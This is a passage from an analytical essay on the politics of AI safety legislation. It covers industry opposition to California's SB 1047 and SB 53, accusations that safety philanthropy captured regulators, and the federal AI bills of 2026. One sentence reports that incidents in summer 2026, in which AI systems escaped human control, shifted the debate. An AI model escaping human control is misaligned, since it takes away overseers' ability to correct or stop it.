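| **Outcome** | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 |

Industry opposition was roughly in proportion to what each bill demanded. SB 53's critics were mostly trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as compliant, rather than asking him to veto the bill. Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction after Newsom signed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) praised parts of it but still objected to a state regulating how companies develop models. A year earlier, OpenAI, Meta and a16z had all opposed SB 1047 outright.

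For a model that cost $1 billion, the largest first penalty under SB 53 is a hundredth of what SB 1047 allowed, so the change is easy to explain on the interest view. It is harder to explain on the target view, because the sponsors now included a founder who had worked for FTX.

### What the opponents wrote about SB 1047

Trade associations objected to SB 1047 within weeks of its introduction. On March 11, 2024 the Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation. Two weeks later a coalition led by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Most of the better-known opponents joined after the senate vote in May.

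Fifteen letters from March to September 2024 used four main arguments. Most letters made more than one of them, and the numbers below are minimums:

| Argument | Letters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, innovation or competitiveness | 12 | Google, Meta, OpenAI, National Venture Capital Association |
| Open-source models | 6 | Meta, Mozilla, Y Combinator |
| Federal authority or uniform national rules | 5 | OpenAI, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
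| Liability | 4 | a16z, Y Combinator |

None of the industry letters appears to mention donors or EA, including the long ones from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which runs to fourteen pages, and OpenAI (2024). The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders signed a letter in June. Wiener (2024) replied claim by claim to that letter and to Andreessen Horowitz's public statements, neither of which made an accusation about funding.

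Andreessen Horowitz had invested in nearly 100 AI developers. Its lawyer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that a safety rule for the largest models would also apply to small companies. Some of his reasoning was poor. He pointed to start-ups that had raised well over $100 million, but the bill's threshold was the cost of training one model. He also counted three existing models above the bill's computing-power threshold for fine-tuning (training an existing model further), but they had used that much computing power in their original training, so none of them would have been covered.

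Ramaswamy's complaint about vagueness was better founded. The bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, but its only definition of the phrase was that it did not mean certainty. He also warned that the paperwork would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech", an accusation of regulatory capture that did not involve donors.

OpenAI objected to a state making the rules. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that federal agencies should handle national security and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill. No amendment could have met OpenAI's objection, because the result would still have been a state law.

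Meta and Google worried more about doing business in California. Meta complained that the bill required companies to meet testing standards that did not exist and put unrealistic duties on open-source developers, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google warned that the state would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

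Some critics had no AI models to protect. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical risks and could make developers liable for what others did with their models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight House members from California then asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, also opposed it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote with the open-source groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face about the bill's effect on open models.

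Other business groups repeated these points. The venture capital association NVCA (2024) raised concerns about innovation and American leadership, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature. In a joint letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), free-market groups complained that developers would have to guarantee the safety of a model before training it.

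Legislators removed several of the provisions that critics had attacked, but few critics changed sides. In an August 23 letter published by the industry association CCIA (2024), a trade coalition acknowledged the changes on perjury and the timing of training but still described the liability risks as "untenable". The House members thanked the Assembly for its improvements but told its Speaker that substantial problems remained (House Science Committee Democrats). Eight groups, including the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, complained in their veto request that parts of the bill went further than the EU AI Act (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*).

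The continued opposition fits poorly with the interest view, which predicts less opposition when a bill's demands become less burdensome. But the bill still imposed liability, and the governor might veto it, so opponents had little reason to settle for a weaker version.

Letters to legislators are also unlikely to show hostility towards donors, because a company's lawyer will write about legal risk whatever its founders think of EA. Y Combinator's letter, for example, covered liability, open source and vague wording. But when someone on social media listed EA-affiliated groups that supported the bill, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, responded, "EA just doing EA things." Goldman reported the remark in July 2024, four months after the first trade associations had objected.

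The letters are better evidence of how opponents recruited people with little at stake. Y Combinator warned founders that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this a scare tactic, because perjury requires a deliberate lie and the bill did not apply to start-ups. But founders who couldn't tell whether the bill applied to them had good reason to be frightened by a warning about jail, and a warning about Open Philanthropy would probably have alarmed fewer of them.

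### The charge against Dan Hendrycks

In July 2024 the technology publication Pirate Wires accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing the safety of AI models, and his nonprofit was sponsoring a bill that would make developers test their models and hire auditors. Pirate Wires argued that Gray Swan would gain customers if the bill passed.

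This charge was more specific than the usual complaint about billionaires because it involved a particular person, a company and a way to profit. Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares in Gray Swan and continuing as an unpaid adviser. He wrote that he worked on AI safety on principle, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to prove their own motives by giving up their investments too.

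Hendrycks's divestment removed his financial interest, but it couldn't show what he had intended when the bill was drafted. The challenge to the investors was fair as rhetoric but unrealistic, since investing is their job and they had never claimed to be disinterested. Hendrycks also advised xAI, but that tie is hard to reconcile with a claim of regulatory capture, because the bill would have applied to xAI too.

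Philanthropy mattered only indirectly to the charge, because opponents could have made it against any sponsor with shares in a testing company, including one with no foundation grants. The charge also did not visibly change the formal case against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener shortly after the story appeared and complained at length about the cost of audits, but did not mention Hendrycks.

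### Why SB 1047 drew more fire than heavier bills

Shah's premise that SB 1047 was unusually controversial is correct. Of the dozens of AI bills in California that year, none drew more disdain from large technology companies, founders and investors, according to The Markup. Another of those bills, AB 2930, covered far more companies. It would have required many employers, landlords and lenders to check automated decision systems for discrimination. Legislators narrowed it to employment, and it failed at the end of August 2024 without drawing widespread opposition from founders or a statement from Pelosi.

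Both bills were in California, so location can't explain that contrast, though it can help explain why SB 1047 drew more attention than Colorado's law. Most leading developers have their offices in California, and SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not have avoided it by moving unless it also gave up its customers there.

The bill's chance of passing explains much of the opposition's timing. Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move quickly: "Now that it has, I feel an obligation to provide input." Wiener had asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023, but its public campaign began only after the Senate vote. This is the pattern we would expect if latent opponents organise when a bill becomes a credible threat. But AB 2930 had passed the Assembly in May, so legislators were also taking that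 bill seriously.

Liability distinguishes the two bills better. AB 2930 would have required a company to check a particular use of AI, while SB 1047 could have made the developer of a general model responsible for a catastrophe that someone else caused with it. One lawsuit could have cost more than years of paperwork. Developers reacted similarly to the shared liability that broke up the Colorado negotiations in 2025. When Wiener left liability for harm out of SB 53, most of the largest companies stopped fighting him.

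Mozilla and academics joined the opposition because of the threat to open models; liability would not have drawn them in. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so opponents feared that the duty to shut models down would amount to a ban on open release. Wiener amended the bill to exempt copies outside the developer's control. Many critics still expected developers to stop publishing weights if they could be sued over other people's changes to a model. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman that he supported the aim of making developers accountable but that the bill ignored models built by researchers and public organisations. Ngo's explanation of the backlash, that safety advocates had threatened open source, fits these opponents well.

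The sponsors are the hardest factor to separate from the others. They wrote the liability terms, so in that sense they caused the reaction to those terms. But SB 53 kept two of the sponsors and replaced the third with another group from the same network, and most of the reaction disappeared. Hendrycks and his nonprofit were no longer in the lead, however, so the comparison can't rule out that a particular dislike of him, or of his center's prominent warnings about extinction, contributed to opponents' anger in 2024.

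Some opponents distrusted whoever would enforce the law. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI start-up, complained to Goldman about "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim" and pointed out that officials could move the threshold. He objected to the board's discretion, and a board chosen by trade unions would have had just as much. Shah could still argue that the movement's reputation made the prospect of officials using that discretion worse.

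SB 1047 was therefore costly in a different way from the bills Shah had in mind. It exposed a few powerful developers to large and uncertain losses, and it also alarmed a wide open-source community. Opposing it was urgent because it had a good chance of passing. Those reasons would explain most of the opposition even if nobody had known who funded the sponsors.

### What else changed between 2024 and 2025

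Changes in federal politics, rather than the bills' requirements, explain some of the difference between the reactions to SB 1047 and SB 53. Joe Biden was president during the fight over SB 1047, and OpenAI could argue that his executive order already dealt with AI safety. Hendrycks had warned that a later administration could rescind the order, and Trump did so in January 2025. Companies that opposed state laws then turned to Congress, where senators tried to make federal broadband money depend on states suspending their AI rules (Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, 2025). A company that hoped Congress would preempt state laws had less reason to fight one state's disclosure law.

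Wiener and the sponsors had also learned from their defeat. Start-ups had feared they might cross SB 1047's threshold, so the sponsors and Wiener based the new one mainly on revenue. They also followed recommendations from the governor's own experts. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the three leaders of that group, and her part in writing the recommendations made the new bill hard to denounce as an EA project.

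Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the final votes, so other companies could no longer claim that the whole industry thought the bill unworkable. But Anthropic had its own reasons for supporting the text, so its endorsement was partly another effect of the bill's lighter demands.

The RAISE Act helps with some of these problems, because New York considered it in the same year and under the same president as SB 53. Trade groups and investors fought the version that passed in June and asked Hochul to veto it. After she and the legislators cut it down to something like SB 53, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it. The two developers' reactions changed after the bill's demands did, while its authors stayed the same. The super PAC campaign against Bores, however, continued after the rewrite.

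New York is also an imperfect control, because SB 53 was already law when Hochul signed and was due to take effect on January 1, 2026. A similar law in a second state therefore added little to companies' costs. Sponsors can reduce the costs a new bill adds, without changing its text, by getting another state to pass a similar law first. The precedent still matters to companies outside those two states. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argued that California's choices in implementing SB 53 would affect how the rest of the country and the world govern AI.

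### Anthropic's positions

Anthropic has not fought every binding rule on AI, so the interest view is wrong if it means that every AI company will fight every such rule. But the company has been a cautious and inconsistent ally of the people who write these rules.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2024 that SB 1047 came too early and that the industry should first agree on voluntary policies. In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators made large changes, including removing the new regulator and most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Anthropic also had doubts about the first RAISE Act. Jack Clark, another co-founder, worried in 2025 that it was too broad and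 that its fines could hurt smaller companies.

SB 53 was easier for Anthropic to support because it required developers to publish the kind of safety policy that Anthropic already published. Competitors with less developed policies would have had more to do. Stigler's theory can explain Anthropic's support as an attempt to gain an advantage over them, and David Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture soon afterwards. But the advantage must have been small, since OpenAI and Google also had safety policies, and a law that requires a few reports a year is not much of a barrier to competitors. Anthropic's founders could also have believed in the law. The endorsement alone is not enough to determine which motive mattered more.

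Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 looks more like ordinary self-interest. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House. The FRONTIER Act set standards for the outside evaluators of AI models, whereas Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model, and the court would not have deferred to the department's judgement. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois.

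Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim thought Anthropic was protecting itself out of fear of a hostile administration, which is a different motive from saving money on compliance. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Encode and Anthropic both came out of the safety movement and had worked alongside each other for SB 53 a year before, but they still fell out when their interests differed.

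Anthropic's record suggests a more modest version of the interest view, in which companies resist rules roughly in proportion to the burden those rules would impose on them, though conviction or reputation may make some companies accept a heavier burden than others. This version is harder to refute, because a defender can explain away almost any endorsement by saying the rule imposed little burden. But it did predict companies' different responses to SB 1047 and SB 53, and to the two versions of the RAISE Act.

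### The federal proposals of 2026

Companies that opposed SB 1047 because it was a state law have had a chance to support a federal one. In June 2026, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That forerunner included a three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced a version that required the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. It kept uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

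A series of incidents that summer, in which AI systems escaped human control, changed the debate. In September the technology industry was publicly warning about AI, and its chief executives were calling for regulation (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive company in bipartisan talks on the Senate Commerce Committee. OpenAI had told Wiener in 2024 that it wanted federal rules, and its support for the talks suggests this was more than an excuse.

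Safety advocates wanted more than the companies had offered. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for mandatory standards set by government and for states to keep the right to go further. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed it, and so did Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. An opponent could still attack the donors behind the first three, but that would not explain why the others signed.

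Three proposals were before Congress by December 4, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would have independent organisations evaluate models but would not set binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally backed the revision.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
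- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people.

The third proposal is a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, who released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). All three proposals would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revision makes federal law a minimum.

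The MONITOR Act and the text of the SAFE AI Act were only days old, so the companies' earlier positions are the best guide to how they will respond. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called that week for standards to keep people in control of AI, which does not amount to endorsing these bills. Anthropic's October draft conflicts with all three bills on preemption and on how easily officials could stop a release.

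Companies may object less to the MONITOR Act than its strictness suggests, because it would largely write into law what the Trump administration already does. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The SAFE AI Act goes well beyond current practice and brings back developer liability, which opponents of SB 1047 could not accept. If OpenAI and Google fight the SAFE AI Act as hard as they fought SB 1047, then their preference for federal rules was a much smaller part of their objection in 2024 than OpenAI's letter implied.

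## The written record: when the capture accusation appeared and whom it named

The companies that wrote to California officials about SB 1047 in 2024 did not mention the donors in their letters, but other people had been making the capture accusation since the previous spring in essays, newspaper articles and social media posts. Most of these are dated, so they can show whether opponents complained of capture before the donors' role in Washington became widely known. They also show whom the opponents blamed.

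### Complaints about EA money in 2022

Journalists were criticising the donors' spending before ChatGPT existed. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published that October, described millions of dollars going into new political committees, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, and compared the dangers that worried the donors to science fiction. FTX collapsed a few weeks later. At the end of November, Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had worked at Google, wrote in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that the movement had gained "alarming levels of influence", was driving the AI research agenda and was creating a race to spread harmful systems.

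These critics objected to the donors and to what they funded, but they did not yet accuse anyone of regulatory capture. Gebru was writing about research, and no serious US proposal to regulate frontier models existed for a company to capture. Hostility to the donors therefore began among people who distrusted the technology industry, more than a year before SB 1047.

### Altman's request for licences

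On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his own industry. His written testimony, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), proposed that the government consider licensing or registration for models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". Developers would have to test these models internally and externally before release and publish the results. A wide range of experts would keep the standards up to date, and governments would look for ways to apply licensing around the world.

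At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued against regulating the technology itself. She wanted rules based on how people used AI, with stricter rules for a system that helped decide on loans than for a chatbot that recommended restaurants. IBM sold AI to other businesses and was not a leader in building the largest models, so both witnesses asked for rules that suited their companies fairly well.

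Senators from both parties liked the licensing idea, but critics on social media quickly called it regulatory capture. They expected it to favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft over new rivals, according to DP Tribune. Clem Delangue, who ran Hugging Face, compared it to requiring a licence to write code. A writer for Econlib, a free-market economics site, argued that the cost of building models already made the market hard to enter and that capture would make entry "virtually impossible". The economist Gans explained how such capture might work. A start-up with a promising model could either apply for a licence or sell itself to a company that already had one. Because licensing would be slow and expensive, the company could probably buy the start-up cheaply.

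People who wanted more regulation were suspicious too. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, told a reporter that Facebook had said for years that it was ready for regulation and then lobbied against it (Newsio reposted the story). Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, thought setting up a new agency would be an effective way to slow regulation.

All of these people could make their case from OpenAI's position in the market. None of them needed to know that Open Philanthropy existed, and its role in Congress did not become news in Washington for another five months. Critics could therefore make the capture accusation without the donors, at least against a company that asked for rules. The accusation was much less useful against rules that the leading companies opposed, and they opposed most of the frontier bills of the next two years. OpenAI, Google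 and Meta all opposed SB 1047, for example, so anyone who called it capture had to name another beneficiary.

Altman moved away from licensing. In May 2025 he told senators that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) described as very different from his first appearance. If licensing had been a plan to shut out competitors, OpenAI dropped it before gaining anything from it. It is at least as likely that Altman found licensing easy to recommend when no bill was close to passing, then adjusted to a president who disliked regulation.

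### Andreessen adds the grants

Three weeks after the hearing, Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) directed suspicion at both companies and donors. It described the fear of AI as a moral panic that people were using to demand new laws. Andreessen told a podcast that he had written the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, 2023), so by his own account the prospect of legislation prompted it.

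In Andreessen's version of Yandle's story about Baptists and bootleggers, the bootleggers are the heads of AI companies, who would profit from a government-approved cartel. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as evidence that bootleggers win. He wrote that reformers had wanted it to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but that the same banks were now much larger.

He then went beyond Yandle by suggesting that a cynic would say some of the Baptists were bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets paid them to attack AI. Anyone who received a salary or grants "to foster AI panic", he wrote, was probably a bootlegger. The passage links to Stanford University, the Brookings Institution and a grant announcement from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated the essay,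 objected that the Stanford researchers had found many benefits in AI as well as causes for concern, so it was false to say they were paid to attack it.

With this addition, later accusers no longer had to show what the donors gained. Andreessen pointed instead to the recipients' gain, their salaries, which are real and easy to find. The same reasoning would discredit cancer researchers, and it would apply with more force to the partners of a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

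Later in the essay, Andreessen called the worry about AI risk a cult that had attracted some industry experts and a number of wealthy donors, "including, until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried". For evidence he linked to a November 2022 article about FTX and AI safety, so the information had been public for months. The donors take up only part of one sentence in an essay that Guzman, in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (2023), put at nearly 7,000 words. If nobody had ever given a grant for AI safety, the essay would have been only a few lines shorter. Andreessen spent far more words on people who worried about hate speech and algorithmic bias, whom he called the "thought police".

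### What Politico found

On October 13, 2023, Politico attached names, job titles and sums of money to the accusation. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022 and given nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to cover salaries in this way.

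Bordelon also described how closely the funder's money and staff overlapped with the AI companies and with the experts who advised Congress:

| Kind of tie | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fellows in government | The offices of Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who led work on AI bills for the majority leader, and of Senator Blumenthal, who wanted licensing; two congressional committees; the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State |
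| Grants to think tanks | $97M to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; $15.5M to RAND in spring 2023, including $10M for biosecurity |
| Other grants | $30M to OpenAI in 2017; $5.2M to the Center for AI Safety in 2022 |
| Investments | Moskovitz joined Anthropic's $124M funding round in 2021; Altman led a $50M investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016 |
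| Boards | Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy sat on Anthropic's board; RAND's chief executive joined the trust that helps to govern Anthropic |
| Family and friends | Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario |

In April 2023, a month before Altman testified, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott sent a detailed licensing plan to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the plan was unfinished and that its funders had no influence on its recommendations. There is no sign that Altman took his licensing proposal from Alstott. But Alstott, whose think tank had a large safety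 grant, had been promoting licensing before Altman's critics called it a scheme by OpenAI, so the donors may have had more to do with the May controversy than anyone knew at the time.

### The replies, and how good they were

Mike Levine, still Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Bordelon that his organisation had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies, select people who believed in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Both pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress, also paid for fellows in Congress.

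Bordelon had found a document from August 2022 that made the reply about selection look incomplete. It said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme would value ideological diversity and did not require a particular worldview, so sharing those interests was more a preference than a requirement. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

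The evidence that the fellows had changed any legislation was weaker than the evidence that they had access. Two of them attended a closed Senate forum on AI, and Open Philanthropy's website mentioned drafting legislation as part of the job. But Young's spokesperson said the fellow in Young's office worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. A fellow on the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on a law about computer chips. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with his licensing plan.

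On profit, Levine argued that rules for frontier models would create costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources", and so would help start-ups and independent researchers. Moskovitz promised to put any return from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had already publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners", which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that Anthropic's allies were arranging licences for its benefit. OpenAI later fought SB 1047 and Anthropic asked for large changes to it, which supports Levine's argument about costs. His argument is weaker on licensing, because a start-up that reaches the threshold also needs a licence and has fewer lawyers to help it get one.

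### Critics who wanted stricter rules

Most of the people who criticised the network in Bordelon's article were not defending the industry. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that AI was already causing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, expected Congress to pay attention to AI only once and didn't want it to waste the chance. Two ethics specialists objected to the funding arrangement. Tim Stretton, who ran a project on congressional oversight, thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted full disclosure of who was paying.

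Raji and Venkatasubramanian believed the donors were helping the AI companies by diverting Congress from rules that would cost the companies money now and by promoting licences that would protect their lead. Companies that opposed SB 1047 a year later complained that the bill, which the donors favoured, would cost them too much. Both complaints can be true only if they are about different rules. A licence could protect OpenAI while liability for catastrophes hurt it. But people who repeated the Politico story during the later fights over liability and safety testing were applying an argument about licences to other kinds of rules.

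Unlike the complaints about Altman, Raji's depended on the donors. She described a network so well funded and coordinated that civil rights groups, which had just held their own briefing on Capitol Hill, could not compete with it. Without the grants, she would still have disagreed about which risks mattered, but she would have had no reason to feel outspent. Her criticism and the article it appeared in fit the target view better than anything Andreessen wrote. They also fit Shah's suggestion that visible attempts to gain influence would provoke hostility even without a frontier bill to fight, although he meant hostility from the industry.

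Politico might still have written about outside money in Congress if Horizon had never existed. Seven weeks after its story on Horizon, it published *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies helped pay the salaries of congressional AI staff through a science nonprofit. Without the safety donors, that would have been the main story about AI fellows in Congress, and it would have embarrassed the companies.

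### How the story spread, and what its dates can prove

Other writers took up the first Politico report at once. On October 14 the conservative magazine The New American published its own version, *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* (Miguel, 2023), which blamed "deep-pocketed companies" for spreading fear to help their bottom line. Open Philanthropy is a foundation, not a company, so the charge had changed within a day. Three days later, Lazzaro (2023) told readers of Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" exerting influence. The secrecy was partly real, as Alstott's email showed, but Horizon listed its fellows on its website.

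*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which Andreessen's firm published on October 16, doesn't mention the Politico story, though he might have been expected to use it. Its long list of enemies includes stagnation, central planning, "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels" and institutions that struggle to justify their funding. It names no safety donor or EA group, and Andreessen insisted that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. He listed "existential risk" with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as different names for one campaign against technology. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that the list spoiled an otherwise powerful case for innovation. Andreessen had probably finished most of the manifesto before the Politico story appeared, so the omission doesn't mean he judged the story useless. It does show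 that one of the industry's angriest opponents of regulation could write at length about his enemies without mentioning who funded them.

The order of events up to this point is fairly clear:

1. Critics of EA complained about its money in 2022, without alleging capture.
2. Critics of OpenAI alleged capture in May 2023, without needing the donors.
3. Andreessen accused people who received grants in June 2023, with a brief mention of wealthy donors.
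4. Politico connected particular donors, companies and congressional offices in October 2023.

The capture accusation predates the exposure of safety philanthropy, so the exposure did not create it. How far the accusation would have spread without the exposure is still an open question. A rumour can circulate for years among a few hundred people and reach millions only when a newspaper attaches names to it. After October 2023, accusers could name the funder, the amount and the senator's office involved, whereas earlier they could say only that somebody was paying for the panic.

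The dates are also weak evidence about causes, because interest in regulation, the donors' spending and the companies' wealth were all rising that year. The public record leaves out whatever investors told each other privately, perhaps well before any of these articles. Congress was already discussing licences when the Politico report came out. The dates would be more informative if the report had appeared when no bills were in prospect and a burst of industry spending had still followed.

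### Sacks and Anthropic

The largest companies had fought SB 1047, so by the autumn of 2025 the capture accusation had shifted to Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53. About two weeks after Newsom signed that bill, David Sacks attacked Jack Clark, who had just published an essay about his fear of the systems Anthropic was building. Sacks accused the company of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025).

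People had made the same argument against Altman in 2023, and it did not depend on the donors. Dario Amodei replied in a public statement on October 21 that Anthropic agreed with the administration on much of its AI policy, that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and that damaging start-ups would make no sense for a business that sold its models to tens of thousands of them. The point about customers is a good one, but a company can sell to start-ups and still want fewer of them to build rival models.

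Albergotti, a longtime technology reporter, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere and said Sacks's accusation was convenient for Anthropic's competitors. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were worried but thought the company hypocritical for building and selling the technology it warns about.

In November, Sacks accused the donors of manufacturing the fear, citing Weiss-Blatt's figure of more than $1 billion. A month earlier, he had accused Anthropic, a company with products to sell. The two charges are compatible, since the donors and Anthropic have many ties. But the quick change suggests that Sacks started from his objection to state laws and was looking for the most persuasive explanation of why they kept passing. He was a venture capitalist before he joined the government, and he had made his view of regulation plain long before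 he cited research on grants.

### OpenAI's subpoenas and the journalism fellowships

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to look for hidden funders behind several nonprofits that had criticised it. It sent them while defending a lawsuit in which Elon Musk was trying to stop it from restructuring its business. The recipients included Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode revealed that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home. He said OpenAI wanted to know about Musk's involvement and also demanded documents about SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said the company had asked for details of his funding and of the journalists and congressional offices his group had talked to.

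Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who had written against SB 1047, defended the subpoenas. He thought it reasonable to ask who was behind a group that had sided with Musk in court. Calvin and Johnston both denied that Musk funded them. The lawsuit against Musk gave OpenAI an obvious reason to ask about him, but it doesn't as easily explain the question about SB 53.

OpenAI mainly suspected that Musk, a competitor, was funding these groups, rather than Moskovitz or Tallinn. That counts against the idea that its hostility to the groups came from resentment of safety philanthropy. OpenAI seems to have assumed that a rich enemy must be paying its critics, and Musk fit that description. Safety philanthropy did make the suspicion more reasonable, because small nonprofits that appear quickly and employ skilled staff must have a source of money.

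Reporting on the subpoenas led to another argument about funding. NBC News published a story about them by a journalist whose salary came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career reporters in newsrooms. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped to fund Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure. Coefficient Giving also funded Tarbell, and the centre had supported reporters at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times.

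Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the centre never directed coverage and that OpenAI was attacking the reporters because it could not fault the facts. A media executive who had worked with the centre told Tani that OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy instead of examining itself. Tani thought that fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but that editors should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by one side of a dispute. His outlet, Semafor, took a Tarbell fellow that year and ended the arrangement after several weeks.

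The target view has a stronger case here than with the subpoenas. NBC's reporter had a real connection to a group in the story, readers did not know about it, and it let OpenAI talk about something other than its treatment of small nonprofits. A reporter on NBC's own payroll could have written the same article without giving OpenAI that opportunity. But the funding affected only how OpenAI responded to the story, since the company had sent the subpoenas before the article existed.

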